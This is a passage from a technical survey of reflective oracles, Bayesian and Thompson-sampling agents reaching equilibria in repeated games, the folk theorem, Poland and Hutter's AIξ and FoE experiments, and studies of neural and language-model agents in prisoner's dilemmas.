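Leike and colleagues take the class of all environments that programs with a given reflective oracle can produce, with any missing probability filled in as above. This class includes every computable environment. Because the programs can be listed, an agent can form a weighted mixture over the class, just as AIXI does over computable environments. Unlike AIXI's mixture, this one is itself in the class it averages over, because its forecasts depend only on the listed programs' probabilities, which a program with the oracle can find.

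To be optimal in some environment of the class, an agent has to compare the values of its actions. It can calculate each value as precisely as it likes, because discounting limits what remote rounds can contribute. However, precision doesn't settle ties. If two actions are worth exactly the same, no finite calculation reveals it, and an agent that waited for the difference to show would wait for ever. The agent therefore leaves the comparison to the oracle. With rewards between 0 and 1, let V(α) and V(β) be the values of actions α and β. The agent asks whether the following probability exceeds ½, where the probability is that of a program built to output 1 that often:

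½ · (V(α) − V(β) + 1)

If α has value 0.6 and β has value 0.5, the probability is 0.55, the oracle answers 1 for certain, and the agent takes α. If the values are swapped, the probability is 0.45 and the agent takes β. If the values are equal, the oracle may give any answer, and either action is optimal. An agent with more than two actions compares the best action so far with the next one.

A program with the oracle can therefore carry out an optimal policy for any environment in the class, and the mixture is one of these environments. So the agent that is optimal under the mixture is a program with the oracle. A computable game with this agent in it is also an environment in the class, so a second agent with the same kind of prior gives it positive weight. In the same way, the first agent's prior gives positive weight to the game with the second agent in it, and the argument works for any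 number of agents.

A single round of matching pennies shows how these questions lead to equilibrium. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let m and n be the probabilities that the matcher and the other player show heads. Heads wins for the matcher with probability n and tails with probability 1 − n, so the formula gives ½(n − (1 − n) + 1) = n, and the matcher in effect asks whether n exceeds ½. The other player wins with heads when the matcher shows tails, so it asks whether 1 − m exceeds ½. If n were above ½, the matcher would always show heads, the other player would then always show tails, and n would be 0, a contradiction. If n were below ½, the same reasoning would make it 1. So n must be ½, and a similar argument shows that m is ½ too. Each program only looks for the better action, so the randomness in their play comes from the oracle.

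Every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, but computing it typically requires more than the oracle. To show how the class lacks the property that Nachbar called purity, Wyeth and colleagues construct a policy that, in round t, uses the oracle to do the opposite of what program number t on the list would do. Any deterministic policy in the class is on the list, say at number 50, and in round 50 it takes an action that the constructed policy never takes in that round.

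### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point argument gives no way to find the table, so Leike and colleagues describe a search. They first number all the questions. At stage k, a candidate table covers only the first k questions, and its entries are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. The search tests the table by running the programs in those questions for k steps each, using the table to answer their oracle queries and stopping any program that makes a query the table doesn't cover. This takes finite time. If the results contradict an entry, the search drops the table. Otherwise it adds a question, makes the entries finer and tests again, going back a stage whenever no extension passes.

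Because a reflective oracle exists, rounded versions of it pass the test at every stage, so the search never runs out of candidates. Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the search can return to it only finitely often. Each entry therefore eventually stops changing, and the limit is a reflective oracle. This makes the oracle limit computable, but the search gives no way to tell when an entry has settled. The number of candidates also grows quickly, from 729 at stage 3 to about 10³⁰ at stage 10.

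The agents' policies are also limit computable, since they are programs with access to this oracle. AIXI itself is not limit computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that only versions of AIXI that come within some ε of the optimal value are.

Leike and colleagues prove that access to a reflective oracle is not enough to decide whether programs halt. Suppose some program could decide this with any reflective oracle, including the limit-computable one. Because that oracle's table is limit-computable, a program that can decide halting can also compute any entry in it to a chosen precision. One could then write a program that computes the entry for the question about its own output, to within one third, and does the opposite. Its output would be definite, because it computes the entry instead of drawing a random answer. The entry would therefore have to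 be exactly 0 or 1 and match the output, which contradicts how the program was written. The earlier contrary program led to no contradiction because it drew only one random answer, which reveals little about the probability behind it.

### Agents who know each other's policies

Leike and colleagues prove one result for agents who know each other's policies and others for agents who have to learn them. If the policies are known, each player's policy should be optimal in a subjective environment that contains the other players' policies, which in turn depend on it. The oracle makes this circular requirement well defined. Each player's program uses the source code of all the players to describe its subjective environment, then queries the oracle to find out which action is worth more, without having to run the other programs to the end. For any computable game, such mutually optimal policies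 exist and are limit computable.

The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that each policy is optimal after every possible history, including those that never occur. Mutual tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma is not subgame perfect. After a single defection by the first player, the second must retaliate, and the two then take turns defecting. At a discount factor of 0.9, this alternation is worth about 2.1 to the second player, while overlooking the defection would restore cooperation, which is worth 3. Mutual tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium only because of a threat that the second player would be better off not carrying out.

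This result involves no learning, and it leaves open how players would come to know each other's policies.

### Bayesian agents who know the game

Leike and colleagues concluded in 2016 that when two Bayesian agents repeat a game with known payoffs, the grain of truth lets one apply Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem, so their play should come to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, point out that that paper neither proved this nor constructed the class of policies the claim requires. Its mixture covers whole environments, while Kalai and Lehrer's players hold beliefs about each opponent's policy.

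The 2025 paper supplies a mixture over policies, ζ, that is itself a policy in the class. The obstacle is a division. A Bayesian forecast divides the weighted probability of the history together with the next action by the weighted probability of the history alone. With the simplicity weights usual in this field, a program may be able to approach both numbers only from below, and then their ratio can err in either direction. Wyeth and colleagues get round this with a program that has its own source code. It uses the oracle to find the probability that it has itself given to the history, and divides by that:

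forecast of action a = Σ w(π) · π(history) · π(a after history) / ζ(history)

The sum runs over all policies π in the class. If the forecasts for all actions add up to less than 1, the oracle assigns the remaining probability, which can only raise ζ. Multiplying both sides by ζ(history) shows that ζ assigns every sequence of actions at least w(π) times the probability that π assigns it, which is the guarantee that a grain of truth provides.

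Each player can now believe that the other follows ζ. That player's best response is also in the class, so ζ covers it and the theorem applies. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. The original oracle handled only two actions. The 2025 paper also extends it to any finite number of actions and to players with different sets of actions.

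The same mixture helps with an agent that is unsure of its own future actions. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. Unlike AIXI, it maximises only over its current action and predicts its later ones from its past behaviour. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's policy belongs to the class it uses for these predictions, but they didn't give a class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is true for the class of policies with a reflective oracle. They leave open whether Self-AIXI then comes to act like AIXI, because the existing argument needs a technical condition that nobody has verified for any class.

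### Bayesian agents who have to learn the game

If the agents don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth is no longer enough to guarantee convergence to equilibrium. In Leike and colleagues' example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the payoffs or that another player exists. Each receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The first agent, who wins when the coins match, repeats α, α, β, and the second always shows α. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one. Either could win every round if the other didn't change its play, the first by always showing α and the second by repeating β, β, α.

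Both agents are nevertheless Bayesians with a grain of truth who maximise their expected reward. A dogmatic prior keeps each of them to its routine by giving very high probability to environments that behave normally until the agent deviates, then give zero reward forever. As long as the agent never deviates, these environments predict the same percepts as the true one, so Bayes' rule never lowers their weight relative to it and the agent continues to expect that deviating would be worse.

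The less the routine earns, the stronger the belief has to be. At a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the routine never falls below 0.63 for the first agent or 0.30 for the second. If an agent believes that deviating leads to disaster with probability h, deviating is worth at most 1 − h. Once the agents have learned what their routines earn, the first agent keeps to its routine if h is above 0.37 and the second if h is above 0.70. The same construction works for any computable policy whose value stays above some fixed amount, so there can be no general convergence theorem for Bayesian agents in unknown games without restrictions on their priors. Leike's thesis shows that the same kind of prior can make a lone AIXI behave badly.

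The second agent could not hold this belief if it knew that it was playing matching pennies. Whatever probability it assigned to the other agent playing heads next, either heads or tails would give it at least a ½ chance of winning. It would therefore always expect at least ½ per round and would not accept ⅓.

Kalai and Lehrer's *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (1995) describes this kind of outcome for players who need not know the game or even think of themselves as having opponents. It shows that players who maximise against their own beliefs converge, under conditions similar to a grain of truth, to a subjective correlated equilibrium. There, each player's policy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything it observes but may be wrong about actions it never takes. The equilibrium is called "correlated" because the players may act on private signals that are statistically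 linked, such as their separate records of a shared past. The two dogmatic agents fit this description. Their beliefs agree with all the evidence they will ever collect, yet each could gain a lot by changing its policy.

### Why Thompson sampling converges

To escape such a belief, an agent has to act against it occasionally, and Thompson sampling makes it do so. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, and follows the optimal policy for that environment for a stretch of rounds. It then updates its weights and draws again. Each stretch lasts until the total discount weight of the remaining rewards falls below a small fraction εₜ of its value at the start of the stretch. With a discount factor of 0.9 and εₜ at 10 per cent, that takes 22 rounds. The stretches get longer as εₜ shrinks towards 0.

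Suppose the second agent in the example gives disaster a weight of 0.99. A Bayesian averages over its hypotheses, so disaster dominates every decision. A Thompson sampler draws a different environment about once in a hundred draws and then acts as if disaster were impossible. The first time it deviates and still wins a round, the weight of the disaster hypothesis drops to zero, because that outcome was impossible under it. How long the sampler acts on each draw also matters, because some opponents reveal how they respond only after several unusual moves in a row.

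Leike's thesis proves that a Thompson sampler is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the expected gap between the value of its policy and the best value attainable from the current history goes to zero in every environment in the class. An agent's subjective environment contains other learners, but it is still a single environment in the class, so the theorem applies to each agent. Leike and colleagues conclude that, for any ε above 0, the probability that an agent's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1 as the game goes on. For example, if the expected gap has fallen to 0.01, the probability that the gap exceeds 0.1 is at most 10 per cent. The result holds for any computable game, whether or not the agents know that the others exist.

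Wyeth and colleagues also require that the prior's weights sum to exactly 1 and that a program with the oracle can calculate them to any precision. The usual simplicity weights sum to less than 1, so a draw could fail to produce any environment, leaving the agent unable to continue. The agent can use a simplicity prior only if the weights are adjusted to meet these requirements.

This result is stronger than Kalai and Lehrer's theorem in that it covers the agents' policies as well as their play. Thompson samplers test each other's reactions, and their actual policies become ε-best responses to each other. But it is weaker about convergence, because it allows lapses to continue forever as long as they become rarer, while Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees that from some round on, play stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

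In both results, agents don't learn how others would act after histories that never occur. If a couple has settled on the theatre, neither learns what the other would have done after fifty evenings at the pub. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since an agent cannot learn about parts of an unknown environment that it doesn't interact with. The equilibrium that learners approach therefore need not be subgame perfect. It may depend on threats that would hurt the player who carried them out, such as tit for tat's retaliation.

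Asymptotic optimality also doesn't account for the harm done by past exploration. It compares the agent with the best policy from the current history onwards, even if the agent has ruined its own prospects. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner never forgives a defection may try defecting once and permanently reduce its reward from 3 to 1 per round. Defecting is then the best response to the partner's permanent defection, so the agent still meets the theorem's standard of optimality. A Bayesian agent that gave enough weight to this risk would have kept cooperating and receiving 3 per round.

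### Who chooses the equilibrium?

One objection to the construction is that the oracle may be selecting the equilibrium that the theorems appear to explain, since all the agents share it and its answers at ties are unconstrained. The main evidence is a proof by Fallenstein and colleagues that, for agents who know each other's policies in a one-round game, every reflective oracle produces a Nash equilibrium and each Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it.

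The stag hunt shows that the freedom goes beyond ties, because the choice is between complete tables of answers that are each consistent. Each player in effect asks the oracle whether the other will hunt the stag with a probability above ⅔, the point at which hunting it too becomes the better choice. An oracle that answers yes to both players is consistent, and so is one that answers no to both. Neither involves a tie, yet the players earn 4 each with the first oracle and only 2 each with the second. A third consistent oracle answers yes to each player with probability ⅔. Both questions are then ties, but the odds are fixed, because any others would break the tie.

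The objection therefore succeeds for agents who know each other's policies. In the battle of the sexes, the couple goes to the theatre every evening under one oracle and to the pub under another. In chicken, the oracle can determine which player gets 4 and which gets 1. Fallenstein and colleagues still achieve their stated aim of showing that game theory doesn't need to treat players as special objects outside the environment, but they don't explain why players would reach one equilibrium instead of another.

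Learners depend less directly on the oracle. A Bayesian agent responds to its mixture, not to the other agent's actual policy, so the two policies are not defined in terms of each other. Where one action is clearly better under the agent's beliefs, the oracle has to report that action. The equilibrium then depends heavily on the prior, as it does with trigger policies, where the players' initial weights determine whether they cooperate for ever. However, the oracle also affects the mixture, because it fills in the missing probabilities of programs that may not halt. Wyeth and colleagues use this influence to explain how two actions in matching pennies can have exactly equal values. Neither they nor Leike and colleagues work out how much the final equilibrium depends on the oracle and how much on the priors.

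Agents that share an oracle share the probabilities of its answers, but each answer is drawn independently. Two agents who ask the same question at a tie can get different answers. They therefore cannot use the oracle to agree on a random choice, such as which of them gives way in today's game of chicken.

Even that is a strong assumption. Wyeth and colleagues call it critical and find it hard to justify, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Different oracles allow programs to produce different environments, and no single oracle covers them all. An agent with one oracle may therefore give no weight to an opponent that uses another, in which case its prior lacks a grain of truth. Opponents that are ordinary computable programs don't cause this problem, because every reflective oracle's class includes them.

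### How long convergence takes

None of the theorems bounds how long play takes to come close to equilibrium. For Bayesian agents in a known game, one can bound the expected number of bad forecasts. An opponent whose program is 1,000 bits long starts with a prior weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the expected number of rounds in which forecasts are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 35,000. But those rounds can come at any time, and the bound applies only to forecasts of the next round.

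Thompson sampling can take far longer, because the prior determines how often the agent tries anything new. If the agent in the coin game gives disaster a weight of 0.999999, it needs about a million draws on average before it tests the belief. Each draw lasts at least 22 rounds, so the average wait is at least about 22 million rounds.

Leike's thesis has a more quantitative result for recoverable environments, in which an agent can make up for any mistake. Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in these environments, meaning that its average shortfall per round compared with the best policy goes to zero. The result still doesn't bound how long this takes, and it doesn't cover an opponent who never forgives a defection, because such an opponent makes the environment unrecoverable. The missing bound is more serious because the agent discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9,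 an equilibrium reached after millions of rounds is worth almost nothing to the agent at the start.

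## Cooperation in repeated play

Two agents who care only about their own reward can cooperate for as long as they keep meeting, because each agent's move affects what the other does later. In the prisoner's dilemma of section 1, an agent gets 3 each round the other cooperates, plus 1 whenever it defects itself. An agent that cooperates gives up the extra 1, so it will cooperate only if it expects to gain more than that later.

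### When cooperation pays

Tit for tat answers a defection by defecting in the next round. Each defection against it therefore adds 1 to the agent's reward in the current round and takes 3 from the next. It has no other effect, because tit for tat looks back only one round. Measured from the round in which it happens, a defection changes the discounted total by

1 − 3δ

This is zero or negative when δ is at least 1/3, so steady cooperation is optimal in that range. The argument covers every alternative to cooperation, not just the two compared in section 1, because any other policy adds some defections and each one changes the total by the same formula. At δ = 0.9, every defection reduces the total by 1.7.

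A learner doesn't know at first that it faces tit for tat. Suppose it assigns probability q to tit for tat and 1 − q to a player that always defects. If it cooperates in the first round, it loses 1 for certain and gains 3δ with probability q, so cooperating is worthwhile if q exceeds 1/(3δ), or about 0.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. If q is lower, the learner does better to defect in the first round and observe the other player's move. If the other player cooperated, it must be playing tit for tat, and the learner cooperates from then on.

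Whether a reward-maximiser cooperates depends on how strongly the other player reacts to its moves, not on how kind that player is. Suppose a lenient partner cooperates 90 per cent of the time after a cooperative move and 60 per cent of the time after a defection. Steady cooperation earns 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 per round and steady defection earns 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, so a reward-maximiser always defects against this partner. If the partner cooperated only 40 per cent of the time after a defection, steady defection would earn 2.2, and a patient agent would cooperate.

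Cooperation of this kind also depends on the players expecting future rounds. In a last round that both players know about, neither can respond to a defection, so defecting gains 1 with no later penalty. If each player is sure that the other will defect in the last round, their moves in the round before cannot influence it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Agents that discount an endless series of rewards avoid this problem. Hutter's original AIXI has a finite lifetime, so it does not avoid the problem automatically, but it has a reason to cooperate until near the end if it gives enough weight to partners like tit for tat.

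### The folk theorem

Tit for tat is one of many policies that can sustain cooperation. The folk theorem describes everything that such policies can achieve. It got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone published it.

Players in a repeated game can achieve a range of pairs of average rewards by mixing the game's outcomes in different proportions over time. Each player has a floor, the lowest reward its opponent can hold it to when the player responds as well as it can. According to the theorem, every achievable pair that puts both players above their floors is produced by some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided the players are patient enough.

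To build such an equilibrium, let the players follow a fixed schedule of moves that yields the chosen averages. If either departs, the other holds it to its floor from then on. A player that departs can gain a few points once but loses some in every later round, and if it is patient, the later losses outweigh the gain.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's floor is 1. If both players respond to any defection by defecting forever, permanent cooperation is an equilibrium when the discount factor δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as with tit for tat, and gives each player 3. Permanent defection is an equilibrium at any δ and gives each player 1. Two agents that are proven to converge to equilibrium could therefore earn 3 each or 1 each.

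Repeated play can also produce uneven results. Suppose one player defects every second round while the other always cooperates, so the first averages 3.5 per round and the second 1.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is also an equilibrium if any departure from the pattern triggers permanent defection. Choosing among the arrangements that both players prefer to mutual defection is a bargaining problem.

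Convergence rules out a long-run average reward below 1, since an agent can always get that much by defecting. In matching pennies, each player can guarantee an average of 2 and the rewards always add up to 4, so convergence leaves only an average of 2 for each. The convergence theorems of section 3 therefore narrow down the outcome least in games where the players can gain by cooperating.

### Poland and Hutter's two learners

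In a 2005 experiment, Poland and Hutter tested which of these outcomes learners reach. They ran AIξ against fixed opponents, a second AIξ, and a very different learner called FoE ("follow or explore").

FoE tries to learn which of a list of ready-made policies, called experts, earns the most, without forming beliefs about its opponent. Each expert is a table that gives one move, cooperate or defect, for each of the four possible pairs of moves in the previous round, so there are 2⁴ = 16 experts. They include always defecting, always cooperating and tit for tat.

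FoE gives one expert control for a block of rounds and then chooses again. It usually picks the expert with the best estimated record, after adding random noise to the records so that an opponent can't exploit its choice. Otherwise it explores by picking an expert at random. The probability of exploring in block τ is τ^(−1/4), or 1/2 in block 16 and 1/10 in block 10,000. The blocks are necessary because defection looks better than cooperation in any single round, and the benefit of cooperating appears only later. In the simulations, the blocks grow slowly, from one round at the start to about seven after 20,000 rounds.

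AIξ attains the best possible long-run average in every environment of its class if some single policy does. Against any opponent, FoE eventually does at least as well as its best expert would in FoE's situation. FoE trades speed for this generality, since the bound on its shortfall shrinks with the tenth root of the number of rounds, and halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many rounds. Neither guarantee ensures cooperation, because once a partner has settled on permanent defection, defecting in return satisfies both.

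AIξ does not know the payoffs at first. Poland and Hutter had it assume that any untried pair of moves might have a far higher payoff than anything else in the game, which encourages it to explore. In the version they mostly report, AIξ looks eight rounds ahead, then seven, and so on down to two, and then starts again at eight. They stopped at two because an agent that looks only one round ahead would defect and break off a run of cooperation. In another version, AIξ always looks eight rounds ahead.

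Games lasted 100 rounds when only AIξ was learning (longer in a few cases, for comparison) and 20,000 rounds when FoE took part. If a player randomised, Poland and Hutter repeated the game 10 times and usually reported the average.

### Exploration against fixed opponents

In the prisoner's dilemma, AIξ soon defects in every round against an opponent who moves at random, which is the best reply to any opponent who does not react to its moves. Against tit for tat and two tit for tat, it soon cooperates in every round. Two tit for tat looks back two rounds, so it lies outside AIξ's class, but AIξ can treat it as a player who returns to cooperation with probability 1/2 each time its partner cooperates. Such a player resumes cooperating after an average of two cooperative moves, the same number that two tit for tat requires.

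AIξ does not learn to cooperate with three tit for tat. Laplace's rule illustrates how this opponent discourages cooperation. Before AIξ has tried cooperating with a defector, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the other player will respond with cooperation. That probability falls to 1/3 after one failed attempt and to 1/4 after two in a row, even though the third attempt would have succeeded.

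Poland and Hutter attribute the failure to the depth of planning. To find a reason to cooperate three times in a row, AIξ must follow a branch of its tree whose probability shrinks exponentially with the number of moves. The subtree below that branch must then be exponentially large to contain enough reward to make the attempt look worthwhile.

Exploration is harder in the stag hunt because defection already earns a high reward. To get two tit for tat to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gives up 1 in each of two rounds and then gains an extra 2 per round, so it recovers its loss after one round. In the stag hunt, it gives up 2 in each of two rounds for the same gain, so recovery takes two rounds. This difference is enough to prevent AIξ from learning to cooperate with two tit for tat at a planning depth of eight. At a depth of nine it succeeds, but it still fails with three tit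 for tat. The version that always plans the same number of rounds ahead fails with two tit for tat even at a depth of nine. It may start cooperating to explore and then stop in the next round, because its plan now reaches one round further and a different action looks best.

In chicken, the same weakness lets an opponent exploit AIξ. A stubborn player defects until its partner has defected three times in a row, and only then cooperates. Holding out against it earns 0 for three rounds and then 4 in every round, while giving in earns 1 in every round, so holding out catches up in the fourth round. But AIξ gives in and leaves the stubborn player with the reward of 4. AIξ does hold out successfully against a less stubborn player who gives way after two defections. In the battle of the sexes, AIξ also gives in to a partner who goes to AIξ's preferred place only after AIξ has insisted on it three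 times.

FoE learns to cooperate with three tit for tat, and it prevails over the stubborn players in both games. It gives each expert control for a block of rounds, which helps to explain these results. If the expert that always cooperates takes control while three tit for tat is defecting, it earns 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3 in a block of five rounds, for a total of 6, while constant defection would earn 5. FoE can therefore discover and record the benefit of cooperating by chance, without predicting it. But blocks of five rounds begin only after about 2,800 rounds, and AIξ's games usually lasted 100.

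In chicken and the battle of the sexes, both learners adapt to a partner who alternates between the two moves. They also learn to beat such a player at matching pennies.

### When the learners meet

The results change when both players learn. In the table, a player "dominates" if it gets its favourite outcome in most or all rounds while the other gives way.

| Game | Two AIξ agents | AIξ and FoE |
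|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Identical moves; no cooperation learned at different planning depths | Mostly mutual defection |
| Stag hunt | Identical moves | Mutual cooperation in almost half of the runs |
| Chicken | Identical moves; at depths of eight and nine, the deeper planner dominates | AIξ dominates in most runs |
| Battle of the sexes | Taking turns | AIξ always dominates |
| Matching pennies | The matching player always wins, unless something breaks the symmetry; then both alternate | Even in the long run, after a small early gain for AIξ |

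The copies move identically because AIξ is deterministic, so two copies with the same history in the same position make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, they then receive the same reward, so their histories stay the same and they make the same choice again. They never see a round in which one cooperates and the other defects, so they can't learn how the other would react to it. In chicken, they also can't take turns, so they can average at most 2 each instead of 2.5. In matching pennies, identical moves mean that the matching player wins every round.

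Two copies playing the battle of the sexes escape this trap, probably because the game gives them different payoffs. If both make the same choice, they meet, and one gets 4 while the other gets 2. Their histories then differ, and they learn to take turns, which is the best even-handed outcome in that game.

Poland and Hutter tried to remove the symmetry in the prisoner's dilemma by giving the two AIξ agents different planning depths, but then neither learned to cooperate. They only cite a passage in Hutter's 2004 book for a possible reason. One plausible cause is that this type of learner reacts too weakly to a single move. With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the other agent's probability of cooperating in the next round by more than 1/3, unless it also has later effects. But once AIξ has seen 50 responses in a given situation, one more changes its forecast by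 less than 2 percentage points, which will rarely change its next move. Each agent may therefore look to the other like a player that does not react, and the best reply to such a player is to defect.

Pairs that included FoE did little better. In the prisoner's dilemma, two FoE agents usually ended in mutual defection. So did FoE and AIξ, although they sometimes learned to cooperate after one or two of the four possible pairs of moves. In the stag hunt, two FoE agents cooperated in almost half of the runs. Cooperation is easier to sustain there because it is the best reply to a partner who is likely enough to cooperate, even in a single round with no threat of retaliation.

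In chicken, the faster learner usually has the advantage. FoE plays almost at random at first. Against a player who cooperates half the time, defecting earns 2 on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so AIξ quickly settles on defection. FoE then learns that cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0, so it cooperates. In a minority of runs, FoE defects often enough early that AIξ cooperates instead. AIξ loses to a stubborn opponent, however, because it explores too little.

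The test is weaker evidence about AIXI than about AIξ. AIXI may not share AIξ's failure against three tit for tat, since that policy is a very short program and AIXI's planning is not limited to eight rounds. The results for two AIξ agents come from one deterministic game per setting, so they don't show how often a slightly different start would have changed the outcome.

The symmetry problem might also turn out differently for AIXI. AIξ's hypotheses all assume that the other player's current move does not depend on AIξ's current move, but AIXI's prior includes programs in which the other player always makes the same move as AIXI in the same round. After a long and varied run of identical moves, such a program would explain the history well, and AIXI would cooperate if it believed that program. Poland and Hutter excluded these hypotheses, so their experiment can't show whether two copies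 of AIXI would learn to cooperate in this way.

### Why no learner can cooperate with every partner

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning rule succeeds with every adaptive partner, even if all the partners are forgiving. In the paper, two players, Alice and Bob, repeat a game forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Her score is her undiscounted long-run average reward. Her regret is how far this score falls below what she would have averaged by following the best strategy on a fixed list from the start.

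The partners have to be forgiving because otherwise the result would be trivial. In one of Loftin and Oliehoek's examples, Alice can choose between two actions. One kind of Bob coordinates with her for a reward of 2 per round if she only ever uses the first action, and another does so if she only ever uses the second. After one wrong choice, Bob switches permanently to a safe action that gives her 1 per round. Alice can't tell which Bob she faces before she has to choose, so the most she can guarantee against both is an average of 1.5 per round, by tossing a coin at the start and sticking with the action it picks.

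They therefore require Bob to be "open-ended", meaning that if Alice commits permanently to one of the listed strategies after any history of play, her long-run average payoff will be the same as if she had used it from the beginning. Bob may take any length of time to adjust. Some ordinary learners meet this condition, such as fictitious play, which responds to how often the other player has made each move. If Alice has shown heads 1,000 times in a game where both players want to match, she may have to show tails more than 1,000 times before such a partner switches to tails.

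In the game used for the proof, each player picks one of N actions. Alice receives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and the listed strategies are the N ways of always picking the same action. For any learning rule and any N of at least 3, there is an open-ended Bob against whom Alice's regret is at least

½ · ((N − 2)/N)²

minus an amount that one can make as small as one likes. That is about 0.06 with 3 actions and 0.32 with 10, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

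The proof starts with learning rules that eventually settle on one action. Bob first works out which of the N actions Alice is least likely to settle on, which has a probability of at most 1/N. He plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he matches her whenever her previous move was the action he identified, and otherwise keeps playing at random. Alice most likely averages 1/N, although she could have averaged 1 by repeating that action.

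If Alice never stops exploring, Bob can exploit this. Each time she switches to a new action, he works out how long she will probably keep playing it, plays at random for that long, and only then starts to match her. By then she has almost certainly switched again, so she sees only random play and averages about 1/N, although she would have averaged 1 by staying with any one action forever. Bob makes the chance of a mistake smaller with every switch, so the total chance that Alice ever stays long enough to see him match her remains small. Whether a learning rule ever settles can also be random, and combining the two arguments gives the bound for that general case.

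FoE never stops exploring, but Loftin and Oliehoek list it among the methods they show to fail. Its guarantee holds only if a partner's response time grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played, and this Bob keeps increasing the response time beyond that limit.

The result does not contradict the theorem in section 3 that a Thompson sampler's policy comes close to a best response in every environment of its class, because that theorem applies to an agent who discounts. If Bob makes Alice wait 100 rounds before he matches her, a reward of 1 per round after the wait is worth less than 0.00003 at a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting is hardly better than giving up, so Alice can be very close to a best response even if the players never learn to cooperate and she matches Bob only by chance.

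The strongest assumption is that Bob knows Alice's learning rule completely and uses that knowledge to avoid matching her, which makes no sense if he also wants to match. Loftin and Oliehoek leave his rewards out of the proof, so he needs no motive. The theorem shows that any guarantee of success has to assume something about the partner's reasons as well as its willingness to forgive. It does not show that two universal learners who both maximise their reward would fail to cooperate, since they would not normally behave as Bob does. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest requiring Bob's strategy to be the simplest best response to some belief about Alice, but they leave the search for learning rules that succeed under this condition to later work.

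Computability also limits the theorem. A program can play Bob's part by simulating Alice if her rule never stops exploring. But if she might stop, the simulation may never finish, so Bob's strategy may not be computable. It is not known whether some computable learner can avoid regret against every computable, open-ended partner.

### Learning agents trained in mixed company

A learner's earlier experience can determine whether it cooperates. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. The agents spent half of their training games with another learning agent and half with fixed players. Each fixed player has a randomly drawn probability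 of cooperating in the first round and another for each possible pair of moves in the previous round. These are the same kind of opponents that AIξ considers possible. The agents had to infer from the moves whom they were facing.

The team tried two learning methods. The first, a standard one, makes an action more likely if it earned more than expected. The second trains a model to predict the whole game, including the agent's own actions, and uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead. Weis and colleagues designed the second method as a practical approximation to the embedded Bayesian agent described in section 1, which some of them also worked on.

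In results from 10 random starts, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both methods. They ended in mutual defection if the team either told them at the start of each game whom they were facing or removed the fixed players from training. Weis and colleagues explain these results by saying that agents that meet many unknown opponents learn to adjust their play during a game, which gives each a reason to steer the other towards cooperation. In the terms used above, the agents react strongly enough to each other for cooperation to be in each agent's interest.

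In a further test, Weis and colleagues trained an agent only against the fixed players. It learned to identify each one and give nearly the best response, which is also what AIξ aims to do. But when they stopped its training and let a new agent learn against it, the new agent learned to take the larger share of the reward. Expecting only fixed opponents therefore seems to be a handicap, and training with other learners helps to remove it, much as a grain of truth would for a Bayesian agent.

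The agents needed a lot of experience for this. The predictive model started with 200,000 recorded games and then trained on 20,000 new games in each of 30 phases, while AIξ had a single game of 100 rounds. The standard method was also less stable. Pairs of agents that had already learned to exploit others moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

### Language models in repeated dilemmas

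Language models often cooperate in such games without being trained for them. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four recent models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, likewise found that language-model agents tended to cooperate instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium when the prompts covered several rounds and the game allowed joint gains. But most models could follow an explicit instruction to play the best response, and the results varied with the prompt and the model. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, these models are maximising, so their behaviour is weak evidence about universal learners.

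An experiment with scripted partners gives a better idea of what the models respond to. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They varied the partner's strategy, its reputation and the emotions on its computer-generated face, and ran each model 10 times in each of the 18 conditions. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the model, while keeping the larger share for itself.

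The models cooperated in 91.2 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. Reputation had a smaller effect: they cooperated in 61.9 per cent of rounds with partners described as cooperative and 41.5 per cent with partners described as competitive. Extortion works by making cooperation the more profitable reply, so models that understood the strategy and sought only to maximise reward would probably have cooperated more often with extortionate partners. They may have failed to recognise the strategy within 20 rounds, or they may have preferred to punish it. Several of their explanations for their moves refer to tit for tat.

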